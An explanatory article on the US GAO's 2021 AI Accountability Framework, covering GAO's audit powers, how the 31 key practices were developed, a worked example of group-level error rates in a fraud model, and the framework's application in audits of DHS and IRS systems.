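# The US Government Accountability Office's AI Accountability Framework

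## What is the framework, and how was it made?

The AI Accountability Framework is a guide to auditing artificial intelligence systems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits the executive branch for Congress, released it on 30 June 2021 as report GAO-21-519SP. The report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists 31 "key practices" for organisations that build, buy or run AI systems, and groups them under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions to ask and audit procedures, which describe the evidence an auditor should collect, review or seek in interviews. The framework is non-binding guidance. GAO wrote it mainly for federal agencies and the people who audit them, but also for state governments, companies, universities and advocacy groups. GAO still presents it as a tool for agencies on its AI web page.

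### What GAO can and cannot compel

GAO dates from 1921. Federal law gives its main audit powers to its head, the Comptroller General, who serves a 15-year term. Gene Dodaro held the post while GAO wrote the framework; by September 2026 GAO had an acting head, Orice W. Brown. In November 2026 President Trump picked Eric Ueland, a deputy at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), for the job, according to *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process* (Heckman, 2026). A Senate committee has since advanced the nomination, but the full Senate had not voted by 1 December. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reported that day that Senator Thom Tillis was keeping Ueland out of a group confirmation vote.

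The Comptroller General can open an evaluation of any government programme on their own initiative, and must carry one out when either chamber of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction requests it. A federal statute, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, gives GAO the right to see agency records and requires agencies to supply the information it needs. If an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can write to the agency's head, who has 20 days to explain why. If GAO still has not seen the record, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the President, OMB, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress, and 20 days after that can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court can punish disobedience of its order as contempt. In 2017 Congress restated this right to sue and told courts to treat it as continuing until repealed.

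GAO's power to sue for records has exceptions, some in areas where the government has strong reasons to use AI. GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO. The President or the OMB director can also block a suit by certifying that the record belongs to certain categories exempt from public release, such as internal deliberations or law-enforcement files, and that disclosure could substantially impair government operations.

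GAO has narrower power over private companies. It can subpoena a record from someone outside government only if the law or that person's agreement already gives it access to the record. GAO's ability to examine a vendor's model may therefore depend on whether someone secured access rights before the audit began.

GAO can recommend changes but cannot compel them. It recommends new or amended laws to Congress, and it recommends corrections to agencies that they can make under existing law. The head of an agency must respond in writing and state what action the agency has taken, but may decline to follow GAO's advice.

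Inspectors general, the independent auditors and investigators inside agencies, do much of the federal government's auditing. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* explains that, under the Inspector General Act of 1978, they recommend ways to make programmes more efficient and to prevent fraud. They report to Congress every six months, and the report must identify significant recommendations that the agency has not finished acting on. Inspectors general were among the readers GAO had most in mind for the framework.

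### How a government audit works

An audit compares what an organisation does with what it should be doing. Suppose an agency's policy requires staff to test a benefits-screening model every quarter. The auditor uses that policy as the criteria, or standards, for judging the agency, then gathers evidence, perhaps from test logs and interviews with staff. If the logs show that testing stopped a year ago, that gap is the finding, and the recommendation might be to resume the tests and make someone responsible for them.

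Auditors need criteria to reach findings, and in 2020 few criteria existed for AI. Experts GAO consulted suggested drawing them from the audited agency's own controls and stated objectives for the system, from existing law and regulatory guidance, and from established standards in neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity and data privacy. They also warned that the established standards might not adequately cover social and ethical harms.

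Two GAO rulebooks govern this work. The *Yellow Book*, formally the Government Auditing Standards, covers how auditors of government bodies and of organisations that receive government awards do their work and write their reports. The *Green Book*, which is for managers, sets the standards for internal control, the process an agency's managers use to get reasonable assurance that the agency will meet its objectives, report reliably and obey the law. The Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982 requires executive agencies to follow the Green Book, so auditors can use it as criteria when they work under the Yellow Book.

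GAO sorts evidence into three kinds:

- Testimonial evidence is what people tell the auditor, in interviews, questionnaires or expert forums.
- Documentary evidence is existing information such as contracts, database extracts and performance reports. Auditors can use it to support or challenge testimony.
- Physical evidence comes from direct inspection or observation of people, property or events. Watching a caseworker use the benefits model would count.

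The evidence as a whole must then be both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency means there is enough evidence to support the conclusion. Appropriateness concerns the quality of the evidence, which the Yellow Book divides into relevance, validity and reliability. Ten interviews with the team that built a model could be enough evidence but still not be reliable if nobody checked what the team said against the test results.

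The framework cites editions of the Yellow Book and the Green Book that GAO has since replaced. The new Yellow Book, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), governs performance audits (audits of how well a programme works, the usual form for an AI audit) that began on or after 15 December 2025. The new Green Book, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), replaced the 2014 edition at the start of fiscal year 2026, in October 2025. The latest memo on their status, *Professional Standards Update No. 101, April Through June 2026* (Dalkin, Bingham and Gardner, July 2026), lists the new Green Book as effective for fiscal year 2026 and records no change to the Yellow Book in that quarter. The Green Book now requires managers to document the results of their risk assessments and their process for identifying and responding to risks from significant changes. GAO did not write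 this requirement specifically for AI, but an auditor could reasonably ask for both documents when an agency brings in a new AI system.

### The problem GAO set out to solve

By 2021, several sets of principles for AI already existed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had issued five in 2019, and 46 countries had adopted them. The Department of Defense adopted five of its own in February 2020, the US intelligence agencies published theirs that July, and Executive Order 13960 set nine for federal agencies that December. GAO found little in these documents on how an outsider could verify that an organisation was following its principles. Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist and one of the officials who led the work, told FedScoop, for *GAO issues AI accountability framework for agencies*, that independent verification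 was the only way to establish that a system was unbiased, and said "that piece of the conversation has been largely missing."

The systems were hard to inspect for two reasons. Some software is difficult to understand even with full access to it, and some vendors keep the workings of their software secret to protect their intellectual property. Better methods of explanation might help with the first problem but not the second, which is a matter of contracts and law.

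GAO illustrated the stakes with a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a model that American health care providers used to select patients for extra help. The model used past health care spending as a stand-in for need, and Black patients tended to spend less than equally ill White patients. Black patients were therefore in worse health than White patients with the same risk score, and the model failed to select some who should have qualified. Race was not an input, so a reviewer who checked only for that would have missed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with the patients' actual health.

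According to FedScoop, an earlier effort to audit AI at the Department of Defense struggled because the department had no standard definition of AI and no inventory of systems to assess. The department's inspector general recommended in June 2020 that it create both.

Ariga told AFCEA, in *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*, that the framework was "really the first of its kind" in turning aspirations into practices, procedures and questions. *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, in the auditors' periodical INTOSAI Journal, used similar words. The claim is too strong unless it refers only to the US government. GAO's bibliography includes a 2017 AI auditing framework from the Institute of Internal Auditors and a guide to auditing machine-learning algorithms that the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the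 United Kingdom published in October 2020.

### How GAO made it

GAO worked on the framework from February 2020 to June 2021, drawing on three sets of material. An appendix describes the method.

The framework drew partly on 34 interviews with organisations that had experience of designing, developing or deploying AI. Some were with officials from 15 federal agencies, departments and inspectors general's offices, one state body and one international body. The rest were with experts from universities, industry and nonprofits.

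GAO also reviewed the literature. With a research librarian's help, it searched databases of journal articles, government reports and trade publications for work published between January 2013 and the summer of 2020. It chose 58 publications for close reading and added 10 that experts had recommended, for a total of 68. The cut-off came more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the framework covers the machine learning of its day, mostly systems that predict or classify.

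The third was a forum that Dodaro convened on 9 and 10 September 2020 with 23 experts from 20 organisations. Five worked in audit offices, including Tamara Lilly, who ran audits for the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, and Tina Kim of the New York State Comptroller's office. Francesca Rossi came from IBM and Julia Wasserman from Google Cloud. Other participants included Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union; Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic auditing; Karine Perset, who ran the OECD's AI policy observatory; and Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which later produced its own risk framework.

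GAO sent participants a reading package before the forum, which opened with six seven-minute talks on governance. Moderated discussions followed on criteria, obstacles to auditing AI in government, sources of evidence, and testing for bias. Among the obstacles, participants repeatedly raised access to vendors' systems and auditors' lack of expertise.

From this material, GAO staff compiled a list of practices and marked whether each came from testimony or documents. They counted a practice as "key" if two or more independent sources had described it as important for putting an AI system into use. They also considered whether it was relevant to the Yellow Book and the Green Book, and whether it applied broadly or only in certain circumstances. They preferred broad practices because working through each use of AI separately "would've taken us decades", Ariga told FedScoop. As a result, the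 framework contains no exact evaluation criteria and no acceptable level of performance, so an auditor has to find those elsewhere for each system.

The two-source rule applied only to the practices. GAO drew the questions from the forum, interviews, and documents, and based the audit procedures on the types of evidence in the Yellow Book.

### What the two-source rule establishes

The rule measures whether sources agree that a practice is important. Agreement between two informed sources is some reason to take the practice seriously, especially when they have different interests, as a civil liberties group and a cloud-computing company do, but it is not evidence that the practice works. To show that, GAO would have had to compare systems whose owners followed the practice with systems whose owners did not, and see which made fewer errors or treated people more fairly. GAO did not do this,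 and probably could not have, because so few AI audits were on record in 2020.

Two sources is also a low requirement, given a pool of 68 publications and a two-day forum. GAO had other safeguards, chiefly outside review. It sent the draft framework and an outline of the forum's findings to all the forum participants, and incorporated their comments where it thought fit. GAO describes this as independent validation and as protection against leaving out something important. The review probably did protect against omissions, since 23 specialists are likely to notice a missing topic. But the participants were independent only of GAO, not of the framework, which drew on their own remarks. Some had also written works that appear in its bibliography: Raji on auditing algorithms inside companies, Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College on fairness, and Daniel Ho of Stanford on AI in federal agencies.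 The appendix does not define "independent", so the two sources behind some practice could have been a paper and a forum comment from the same person.

The other safeguard was professional judgement. GAO staff used it to weigh challenges and trade-offs and to word the practices so that agencies kept some flexibility, and GAO's own specialists reviewed the result. Such judgement allows staff to reject a poor practice even if two sources support it. The appendix gives no example of a practice that GAO rejected this way, so it is hard to tell how much filtering GAO did.

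## What does an audit under the framework examine?

GAO splits each of the four principles into two groups of key practices. The nine governance practices apply either to the whole organisation or to the individual system. The eight data practices cover the data developers used to build a model and the data the system takes in once it is running. The nine performance practices cover the system's components and the complete system. The five monitoring practices cover checking that a system still works and deciding whether to keep or expand it.

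| Principle | Group | Key practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Organisation | 1.1 Clear goals; 1.2 Roles and responsibilities; 1.3 Values; 1.4 Workforce; 1.5 Stakeholder involvement; 1.6 Risk management |
| Governance | System | 1.7 Specifications; 1.8 Compliance; 1.9 Transparency |
| Data | Model development | 2.1 Sources; 2.2 Reliability; 2.3 Categorisation; 2.4 Variable selection; 2.5 Enhancement (use of synthetic or filled-in data) |
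| Data | System operation | 2.6 Dependency (links between data streams); 2.7 Bias; 2.8 Security and privacy |
| Performance | Components | 3.1 Documentation; 3.2 Metrics; 3.3 Assessment; 3.4 Outputs |
| Performance | System | 3.5 Documentation; 3.6 Metrics; 3.7 Assessment; 3.8 Bias; 3.9 Human supervision |
| Monitoring | Continuous monitoring | 4.1 Planning; 4.2 Drift; 4.3 Traceability |
| Monitoring | Continued and expanded use | 4.4 Ongoing assessment; 4.5 Scaling |

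The performance principle covers documentation, metrics and assessment for both individual components and the whole system. An AI system may combine several models, and each could pass its own test while the combination fails. The framework also covers bias twice, in the data (2.7) and in the results (3.8).

### From a practice to an audit

Under practice 1.2, an organisation should define clear roles, responsibilities and delegation of authority for its AI system. GAO asks what roles and authority are given to the people who design, develop, deploy, assess and monitor the system, and to what extent the organisation has made those roles clear to everyone concerned.

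The audit procedures then set out how to get answers. The auditor first collects organisational charts, the charters of governance boards, and any policies that define who does what. The auditor then reviews them to see whether they define the roles clearly and whether the structure allows timely corrections. Finally, the auditor interviews managers and other staff to find out whether people at all levels understand the roles and structure. All 31 practices follow these three steps.

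Interviews can reveal that a documented control would not work in practice. For example, a chart might give the head of analytics the power to suspend a model, while the staff who watch its output every day believe that only the vendor can switch it off. The control would then fail when the agency needed it. Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel, a GAO assistant director who worked on the framework, told AFCEA that someone must be responsible for stopping a model that is no longer appropriate. A participant in GAO's 2020 expert forum suggested that auditors also collect meeting minutes to confirm that the people named on the chart actually meet.

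### Governance: goals and risks

Under Practice 1.1, on clear goals, the auditor should determine whether the AI system does its job more effectively, efficiently, economically, ethically and equitably than the agency's conventional methods. An agency that never measured how well its old method worked will struggle to make this comparison.

Practice 1.6 calls for a risk management plan specific to AI. The plan should cover operational, technical and societal risks. GAO asks whether the agency has defined how much risk it will tolerate. It also asks about procurement, vendors' packaged software, cybersecurity controls, computing infrastructure and system failure. Before development starts, managers should consider whether AI is appropriate for the task.

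The plan should separate the risks that the AI system introduces from those the organisation already had. In GAO's example, a bank faces financial crime whether or not it uses AI. The auditor checks which risks existed before the system, because managers could otherwise blame a model's mistakes on the difficulty of the subject. One tool GAO cites for this work is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that government departments must complete before they put an automated decision system into production.

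### Data: sources, reliability and bias

For practice 2.1, the main evidence is a provenance record, which shows where each piece of data came from and how it reached its present place. Forum participants wanted auditors to ask who collected the data, in what context, and how it was verified. They also wanted a record of how staff labelled it. People who label images or text sometimes disagree, and one participant warned that a model may become biased if developers discard the disputed examples.

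Under practice 2.2, the auditor moves from reviewing documents to testing data. The auditor obtains samples of the training data, checks that they are accurate, complete and valid, and runs a statistical analysis to verify the agency's own assessment of reliability. The samples should also represent the people the system serves, because a model tends to perform well on characteristics that are common in its training data and poorly on the rest. Under practice 2.3, the auditor asks how developers separated training data from testing data. If the two overlap, the test results will overstate the model's performance in real use.

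Accurate records can still produce a biased system, and practice 2.7 addresses this risk. GAO cites a 2016 study of predictive policing software by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They applied the algorithm to a police database and found that it disproportionately selected low-income and minority communities for police attention, regardless of true crime rates. The algorithm worked as designed, but the data, even if every record was correct, did not represent all the crimes that occurred. The auditor therefore interviews lawyers, social scientists and civil liberties advocates as well as the staff who manage the data.

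### Performance: running tests and comparing groups

Practice 3.3 requires the most technical work. Auditors collect the models, code, operating parameters and training methods, then run test cases through the models. They check whether they can reproduce the developers' results, and they measure accuracy, precision and recall. In a fraud model, precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of all fraudulent cases that the model flags. Auditors can reproduce a past decision only with the version of the model that produced it, so forum participants recommended that agencies keep a snapshot of every version.

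Under practice 3.7, which covers the complete system, auditors mainly review the agency's own tests. These may include stress tests, deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, and trials on data unlike any it has processed before. One forum participant doubted that current methods could support strong requirements for robustness. Where current methods cannot, GAO suggests that agencies consider relying less on AI, supervising it closely, or redesigning the system to make testing easier.

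Practice 3.8 calls for comparing results across groups of people, since good overall accuracy can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. GAO cites NIST tests in which facial recognition generally performed better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women, and better on younger adults than on children and elderly adults.

Checking whether a model treats groups differently requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Forum participants said that some organisations prefer not to collect this information because they fear liability under anti-discrimination law. They thought an auditor should take that fear into account, but an organisation without the data cannot make the comparison. One participant suggested estimating race and ethnicity from surnames and addresses. Another warned that such substitutes can contribute to bias when a model uses them as inputs.

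### Human supervision

For practice 3.9, GAO borrows three forms of supervision from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework:

- With a human in the loop, the system recommends and a person decides. A doctor who consults a tool that suggests cancer treatments works this way.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can take over, as a driver does with satellite navigation.
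- With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can override it. GAO's example is Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 hacking contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It finds and patches software flaws by itself.

The form of human supervision depends on the system's purpose and consequences, and GAO does not assign one to each kind of system. A system that could affect people's civil rights may need closer supervision. The auditor judges whether the system gives its supervisor accurate information they can interpret, and collects assessments of how work is divided between people and the system. For example, workload figures could show that a caseworker who must approve several hundred flagged claims a day may be supervising in name only.

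### Monitoring: drift, retirement and scaling

Data drift is a change in the statistical properties of a system's input data compared with its training data. This may happen to a benefits model if a recession brings in many first-time claimants. Model drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outputs the model predicts. For example, if fraudsters change their methods, the inputs that once predicted fraud may stop doing so.

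Under practice 4.2, the agency should set an acceptable range for each kind of drift. It may need to retrain any component that drifts outside that range. How often it should check for drift depends on how the system is used. GAO contrasts software that recognises objects, whose appearance changes slowly, with software that detects phishing, where attackers adapt to avoid detection.

Practice 4.4 concerns whether a system is still worth keeping. Agencies should have measures for deciding when to retire a system and a procedure for retiring it. One forum participant said that a model trained on 2019 traffic might have been useless in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic sharply. In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs decided to retire a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. Officials concluded that it did not improve on existing methods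 enough to justify the extra cost, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of how agencies buy AI. They did not write down what they had learned, although the department had several other AI projects for suicide prevention.

Under practice 4.5, an agency should identify the conditions for expanding a system's use, because a system that works in one place may fail in another. In another case from the 2026 review, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Officials found that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected further errors in regions unlike those in its training images. GAO found that the officials had not documented what they told the vendor about accuracy, so colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract might not have learned of the problem. FEMA has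 since retired the system.

### A worked example

This example is invented. A state agency uses a model to flag benefit claims for fraud investigation. Its developers report that the model was 92% accurate on 10,000 past cases whose true outcome they know. Group A supplies 80% of the cases and group B supplies 20%. The model is 95% accurate on group A and 80% accurate on group B, and the overall figure is the weighted average:

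0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 76% + 16% = 92%

The developers' figure is correct, but the model makes 400 errors in group A's 8,000 cases and 400 in group B's 2,000, so group B accounts for half of the errors with only a fifth of the cases.

Accuracy also leaves out what kind of errors they are. Suppose that 5% of the cases in each group are fraudulent and that the results break down as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
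|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent cases caught | 320 | 80 |
| Fraudulent cases missed | 80 | 20 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 320 | 380 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 50% | 17% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 4% | 20% |

The model catches the same share of fraud in both groups, but an honest claimant in group B is almost five times as likely to face an investigation. The developers chose to measure accuracy, but a model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate on these cases, which is more accurate than the agency's model. An auditor could question that choice under practice 3.6, which covers metrics for the whole system.

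Practice 3.8 exposes the gap most directly. The auditor would ask for results by group and, if the agency had none, would request the individual cases and calculate them. The auditor would then run the cases through the model under practice 3.3 to confirm the figures. To look for a cause, the auditor would examine the training data under practices 2.2 and 2.7. The data might include too few cases from group B, or past investigators might have looked harder at group B, so that the records reflect where they searched as well as where fraud occurred.

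Appeals are another source of evidence. Forum participants recommended that auditors examine what people complain about, how quickly the agency responds, and whether it uses the results to improve the system. A high rate of successful appeals from group B would point to the same problem. This evidence might come late, though, because appeals can take years to resolve. One participant's organisation took five years to resolve disputes, and another's had a seven-year backlog.

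The gap would also matter if the agency wanted to expand into a region where group B made up 60% of cases. If accuracy for each group stayed the same, the model would be only 86% accurate overall there (0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 80%). Under practice 4.5, the agency should calculate this before expanding.

### No pass mark

The framework sets no limit on the gap, so the auditor has to decide whether 15 percentage points is too large. GAO left out performance levels because many of them depend on the use or the field. That is reasonable, since a gap that would be tolerable in software that sorts an agency's mail could be unacceptable in software that stops people's benefits.

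What an auditor compares also depends on the definition of fairness, which forum participants noted may need to differ between programmes. The auditor would find no disparity if the invented agency defined fairness as catching the same share of fraud in each group, but a large one if the agency defined it as protecting honest claimants equally.

One participant proposed that auditors use the organisation's own definition of bias. GAO took the same approach to ethics more generally. Ariga told AFCEA that the framework has auditors check whether an organisation has stated its own ethical values and how its processes measure up to them, rather than prescribing values. This gives agencies considerable influence over the standard that auditors apply to them. If an agency promises a gap of no more than five points, the auditor can use that limit as a clear criterion for a finding. If it promises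 nothing, the auditor can criticise the missing metric or risk tolerance, but needs another basis, such as anti-discrimination law, to object to the gap itself.

Auditors can still criticize an agency for choosing a lenient limit, because they should also assess whether its metrics suit the use and whether it based its acceptable range of drift on a risk assessment. But these are matters of judgement, so the agency can dispute them more easily than a missed numerical target.

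GAO also says the framework has no specific criteria for cybersecurity or privacy risks. Under practice 2.8, the auditor reviews security plans, security tests and privacy assessments, and checks whether the agency promptly corrected the problems they identified. The auditor must take the standard for adequate security from elsewhere, such as the federal information security law. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) likewise finds no specific technical controls in the framework, and concludes that it cannot detect or prevent low-level attacks on the infrastructure that lets several AI agents work together. Privacy criteria remain hard to find. In a 2026 review covered by ExecutiveGov, GAO found that OMB guidance did not clearly explain how agencies should evaluate and audit AI systems that process sensitive information.

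Not every practice applies to every system. Practice 2.5, for instance, is irrelevant to a model whose developers used no synthetic or filled-in data. Auditors therefore have to select practices as well as criteria, and two teams could reasonably choose differently for the same system.

### Expertise and access

Some auditors may be unable to carry out the technical procedures. One forum participant, a cybersecurity auditor, said their team understood security and compliance but needed data scientists to interpret the algorithms. Participants recommended that audit offices build their own expertise and form partnerships with specialists. One noted that federal agencies had already borrowed staff from universities and other bodies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The cybersecurity auditor also wanted to work closely with the experts developing the AI project. Those developers can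 help, but they have an interest in the result, so an auditor would also want advice from someone outside the project.

Auditors can learn in detail how a model works by reading its code, but one participant said that such audits may take up to five years. By then the agency might have replaced the system. Input-output tests are often more practical. The auditor feeds in cases and checks whether the results stay within limits that the agency set beforehand. In the invented fraud example, such tests could reveal the gap. Khakoo-Mausel told AFCEA that documentation is the key audit method for AI, because people cannot re-create what an AI system did as they can with a traditional, static model. But the agency or its vendor writes the documents, which is a good reason for auditors to run test cases too where they can.

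Vendors may resist both kinds of inquiry. Forum participants said developers worry that access to source code or methods would let others reverse-engineer their products. Releasing training data for review can also put people's privacy at risk, for example when a model was trained on patients' medical records.

The forum's main solution was to write access into the contract. GAO adopted this in its discussion of practice 1.6, where it says that contracts with vendors should provide appropriate access to data, models and parameters. Canada's government, for example, keeps the right to access and test proprietary software when a specific audit, investigation or court case requires it, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Such a clause can determine whether GAO gets access, because its power to subpoena companies is so limited.

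Five years later, agencies still had trouble with expertise and contracts. Officials at all five agencies in the 2026 purchasing review told GAO they had limited access to technical experts and difficulty with data rights, contract terms and testing. FEMA officials had used an existing contract to buy a disaster planning tool because a new contract would have taken too long. The existing contract's terms did not allow them to require the vendor to run tests after the award. In April 2025, OMB had told agencies to include testing requirements in their contracts and, when conducting independent evaluations, to use test data the vendor cannot see.

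In later guidance on buying large language models, OMB also said that agencies should not require vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). Agencies should still seek enough documentation to assess how the vendor manages risk. An auditor of such a model will probably be unable to collect the model itself under practice 3.3, and will have to work from the vendor's documents and from test cases.

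## What has its use in audits shown?

In February 2024 GAO published an audit of how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used AI for cybersecurity. One of GAO's directors described it as a first attempt to apply the framework. The audit took 17 months and began with DHS's use-case inventory, the list of AI uses that federal agencies must keep.

### Two listed systems, one of them AI

DHS components proposed 79 AI uses for the 2022 inventory. The department's technology office cut these to 21, two of which concerned cybersecurity. Both belonged to Automated Indicator Sharing, a service that the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses to exchange cyber threat information with companies, other agencies and foreign partners.

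GAO planned to audit both. One, Automated Scoring and Feedback, attaches a confidence score to incoming threat information. In July 2023, after a series of interviews and document requests, CISA staff told GAO that they had not built it as AI and did not consider it AI. They also said they did not understand how to remove it from the inventory. It was still on the public list that November.

Officials in the technology office disagreed, saying they had listed the tool because it met the broad definition of AI in Executive Order 13960. But they said they relied on each part of the department to classify its own systems. GAO concluded that the inventory was inaccurate and that the error cast doubt on the rest of the inventory. The checking process was clearly weak, but it is less clear that CISA's staff were right about the tool. GAO reports no technical examination of the tool, and the framework's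 own description of AI is broader than the statutory definitions.

That left Automated PII Detection, which looks for personally identifiable information, such as names, email addresses and Social Security numbers, in the threat reports that CISA receives. The software flags possible cases, and an analyst removes any personal details not directly related to the threat before CISA shares the report. Analysts originally checked every report that might contain such details. When there were too many, CISA changed the rules so that analysts saw only reports with more than one type of personal information.

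### Eleven practices, five grades

GAO judged the system against 11 of the 31 key practices. It chose practices that together covered all four principles, suited an early stage of AI adoption and were highly relevant to this system. It left out the practices on bias, on drift, and on security and privacy. Omitting security and privacy is surprising for a privacy tool, although GAO did consider privacy law under the practice on compliance. It also left out practice 3.3, under which auditors run test cases through a model.

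GAO graded each practice by how many of the framework's questions the agency could answer with evidence. One analyst justified each grade and a second reviewed the justification.

| Key practice | Implemented | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Stakeholder involvement | Fully | CISA had consulted other agencies, companies and civil liberties groups since 2015 |
| 1.7 Specifications | Fully | Documents explained how the technical requirements served the system's goals |
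| 1.8 Compliance | Fully | DHS had carried out the privacy reviews and assessment that the law requires |
| 3.9 Human supervision | Fully | Analysts had written procedures for reviewing flagged reports |
| 1.1 Clear goals | Mostly | CISA measured accuracy but not speed, which was also a goal |
| 3.1 Component documentation | Mostly | CISA compared several language tools before choosing one, but did not document whether it had optimised the settings |
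| 1.2 Roles and responsibilities | Partially | A general project process named no roles for this system |
| 4.1 Monitoring plan | Partially | The plan covered the wider sharing service but not this part of it |
| 3.5 System documentation | Minimally | CISA had not documented how it tested performance before deployment |
| 2.1 Data sources | Not at all | CISA had no record of the data used in development |
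| 2.2 Data reliability | Not at all | Officials knew of no assessment |

Both data failures occurred because CISA had developed the system more than three years earlier, the people involved had left, and the agency kept records for only three years. Officials thought the developers might have used invented names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. They considered the data adequate but had nothing to support that.

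GAO relied on documents and interviews, and does not describe running its own tests on the software. The documents still allowed it to challenge what officials said. For example, CISA supplied five test reports, but only two concerned Automated PII Detection. One of those covered the human review function, and the other described tests that CISA ran after putting the version into use.

A senior official objected that the department's existing processes did not require this much documentation, and that the system was older than federal guidance on AI. GAO replied that CISA had updated the system as recently as May 2022, and that the department's own AI strategy called for continual validation. Citing the strategy mattered because the framework is voluntary, and an agency can less easily dismiss a finding that it has broken its own commitment.

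### What DHS changed

GAO made eight recommendations, one on the inventory and one for each of the seven practices that CISA had not fully implemented. DHS agreed with all eight. GAO has since closed them all as implemented, citing steps DHS took between September 2024 and January 2025.

Some of these steps involved more than filing documents. A manager in each part of DHS is now responsible for the accuracy of its inventory entries. CISA built a dashboard that shows the number of detections, the rate of false detections and the time from detection to sharing, and analysts check it monthly. CISA also wrote a monitoring plan that includes manual and automatic tests.

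The recommendation on data sources was resolved less satisfactorily. GAO had asked CISA to document the data used to develop the system. It closed the recommendation after CISA produced a design document that, according to GAO's summary, describes how threat reports arrive from outside partners and in what format. Those reports are the data the system processes now, not the data used to develop it. The original records were probably unrecoverable, so GAO may have accepted the best available substitute, but it does not explain this in its published note.

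### Two audits of the tax agency

GAO has also used the practices as criteria at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *Tax Gap* (2024) examined how the IRS estimates the difference between the taxes people owe and those they pay on time. The estimate depends partly on audits of a sample of tax returns. For tax year 2019, the IRS chose half of an 8,000-return sample with AI models that predict the risk and size of underpayment, and from 2020 it used only the AI method.

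GAO compared the IRS's records with several practices and found that no set of documents would allow an analyst to run or update the models. The finished documents, for instance, included an instruction to divide the data before running it but no explanation of how to do so. Other documents were drafts, and one conflicted with other records. Officials explained that they still considered the project a pilot, although they had already abandoned the old method. The IRS improved its records of staff roles and model variables while reviewing GAO's draft report.

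The IRS agreed to the recommendations, and by August 2025 it had completed most of the documentation, including its choice of models, technical specifications, and when to update the models. It had not finished the process for assessing and validating them. Officials said in May 2025 that this work was on hold because of competing priorities. A broader plan for evaluating the new sampling method was also incomplete. GAO had based its recommendation for that plan on the Green Book and its own guidance on pilot projects, so the framework was only one source of the audit's criteria.

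GAO's other 2024 audit examined how the IRS chooses tax returns to audit, after a Stanford study found that Black taxpayers were roughly three to five times as likely as others to be audited. According to FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*, GAO found no evidence of a comprehensive review of the rules in the Dependent Database, the IRS's main tool for flagging returns. Some of the database's risk scores differed by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. GAO urged the IRS to follow the framework's monitoring practices.

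The Dependent Database runs on rules that human experts wrote. GAO counts this as "first-wave" AI, though many people would call it ordinary software. Because GAO's definition is broad, the framework also covers older systems that affect many people.

### Citing the framework is not the same as using it

Several other GAO publications mention or resemble the framework without showing that auditors applied it. In testimony on the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), GAO described the department's growing use of AI and its difficulties with hiring, budgets, sensitive data and buying generative AI tools. GAO then offered the framework as something VA could use, but did not grade any VA system against its practices. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Offers Framework for Responsible AI Use at VA* (2025) also presented the framework as advice to VA.

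To study generative AI, GAO selected 12 agencies, reviewed the inventories of 11 of them, grouped the challenges the agencies reported, and interviewed White House officials. These methods can show how widely agencies use generative AI and what difficulties they face with it, but not whether a particular system is well run.

Inspectors general have also audited AI. In 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration published *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, and the Defense Department's inspector general published an evaluation of how the department's chief AI office governs and buys AI. Both reports cover topics that are in the framework, but inspectors general can take their criteria from department policy, law or the Green Book, so this overlap is not evidence that use of the framework has spread.

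Evidence from abroad is thinner still. The INTOSAI Journal publicised the framework to national audit offices, which suggests interest but not adoption.

GAO has applied the framework to itself, at least in part. Its *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, draws on the framework, the Green Book and other sources, and commits GAO to the standards it sets for the agencies it audits. GAO rated its own maturity as "developing" in governance, choice of uses, workforce and monitoring. It gave data and infrastructure the lowest grade, "foundational", and gave no area the highest. It has not yet created its planned system for recording where data came from and how staff changed it. Data was also CISA's worst area, which suggests that the problem is common even among organisations that know the practices well.

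### The Defense Department review

In October 2026, GAO reported on "Responsible AI" at the Department of Defense (DOD), the department's approach to making its AI safe and trustworthy. GAO measured AI projects against six tenets that DOD had set for itself in a May 2021 memorandum, rather than against GAO's key practices.

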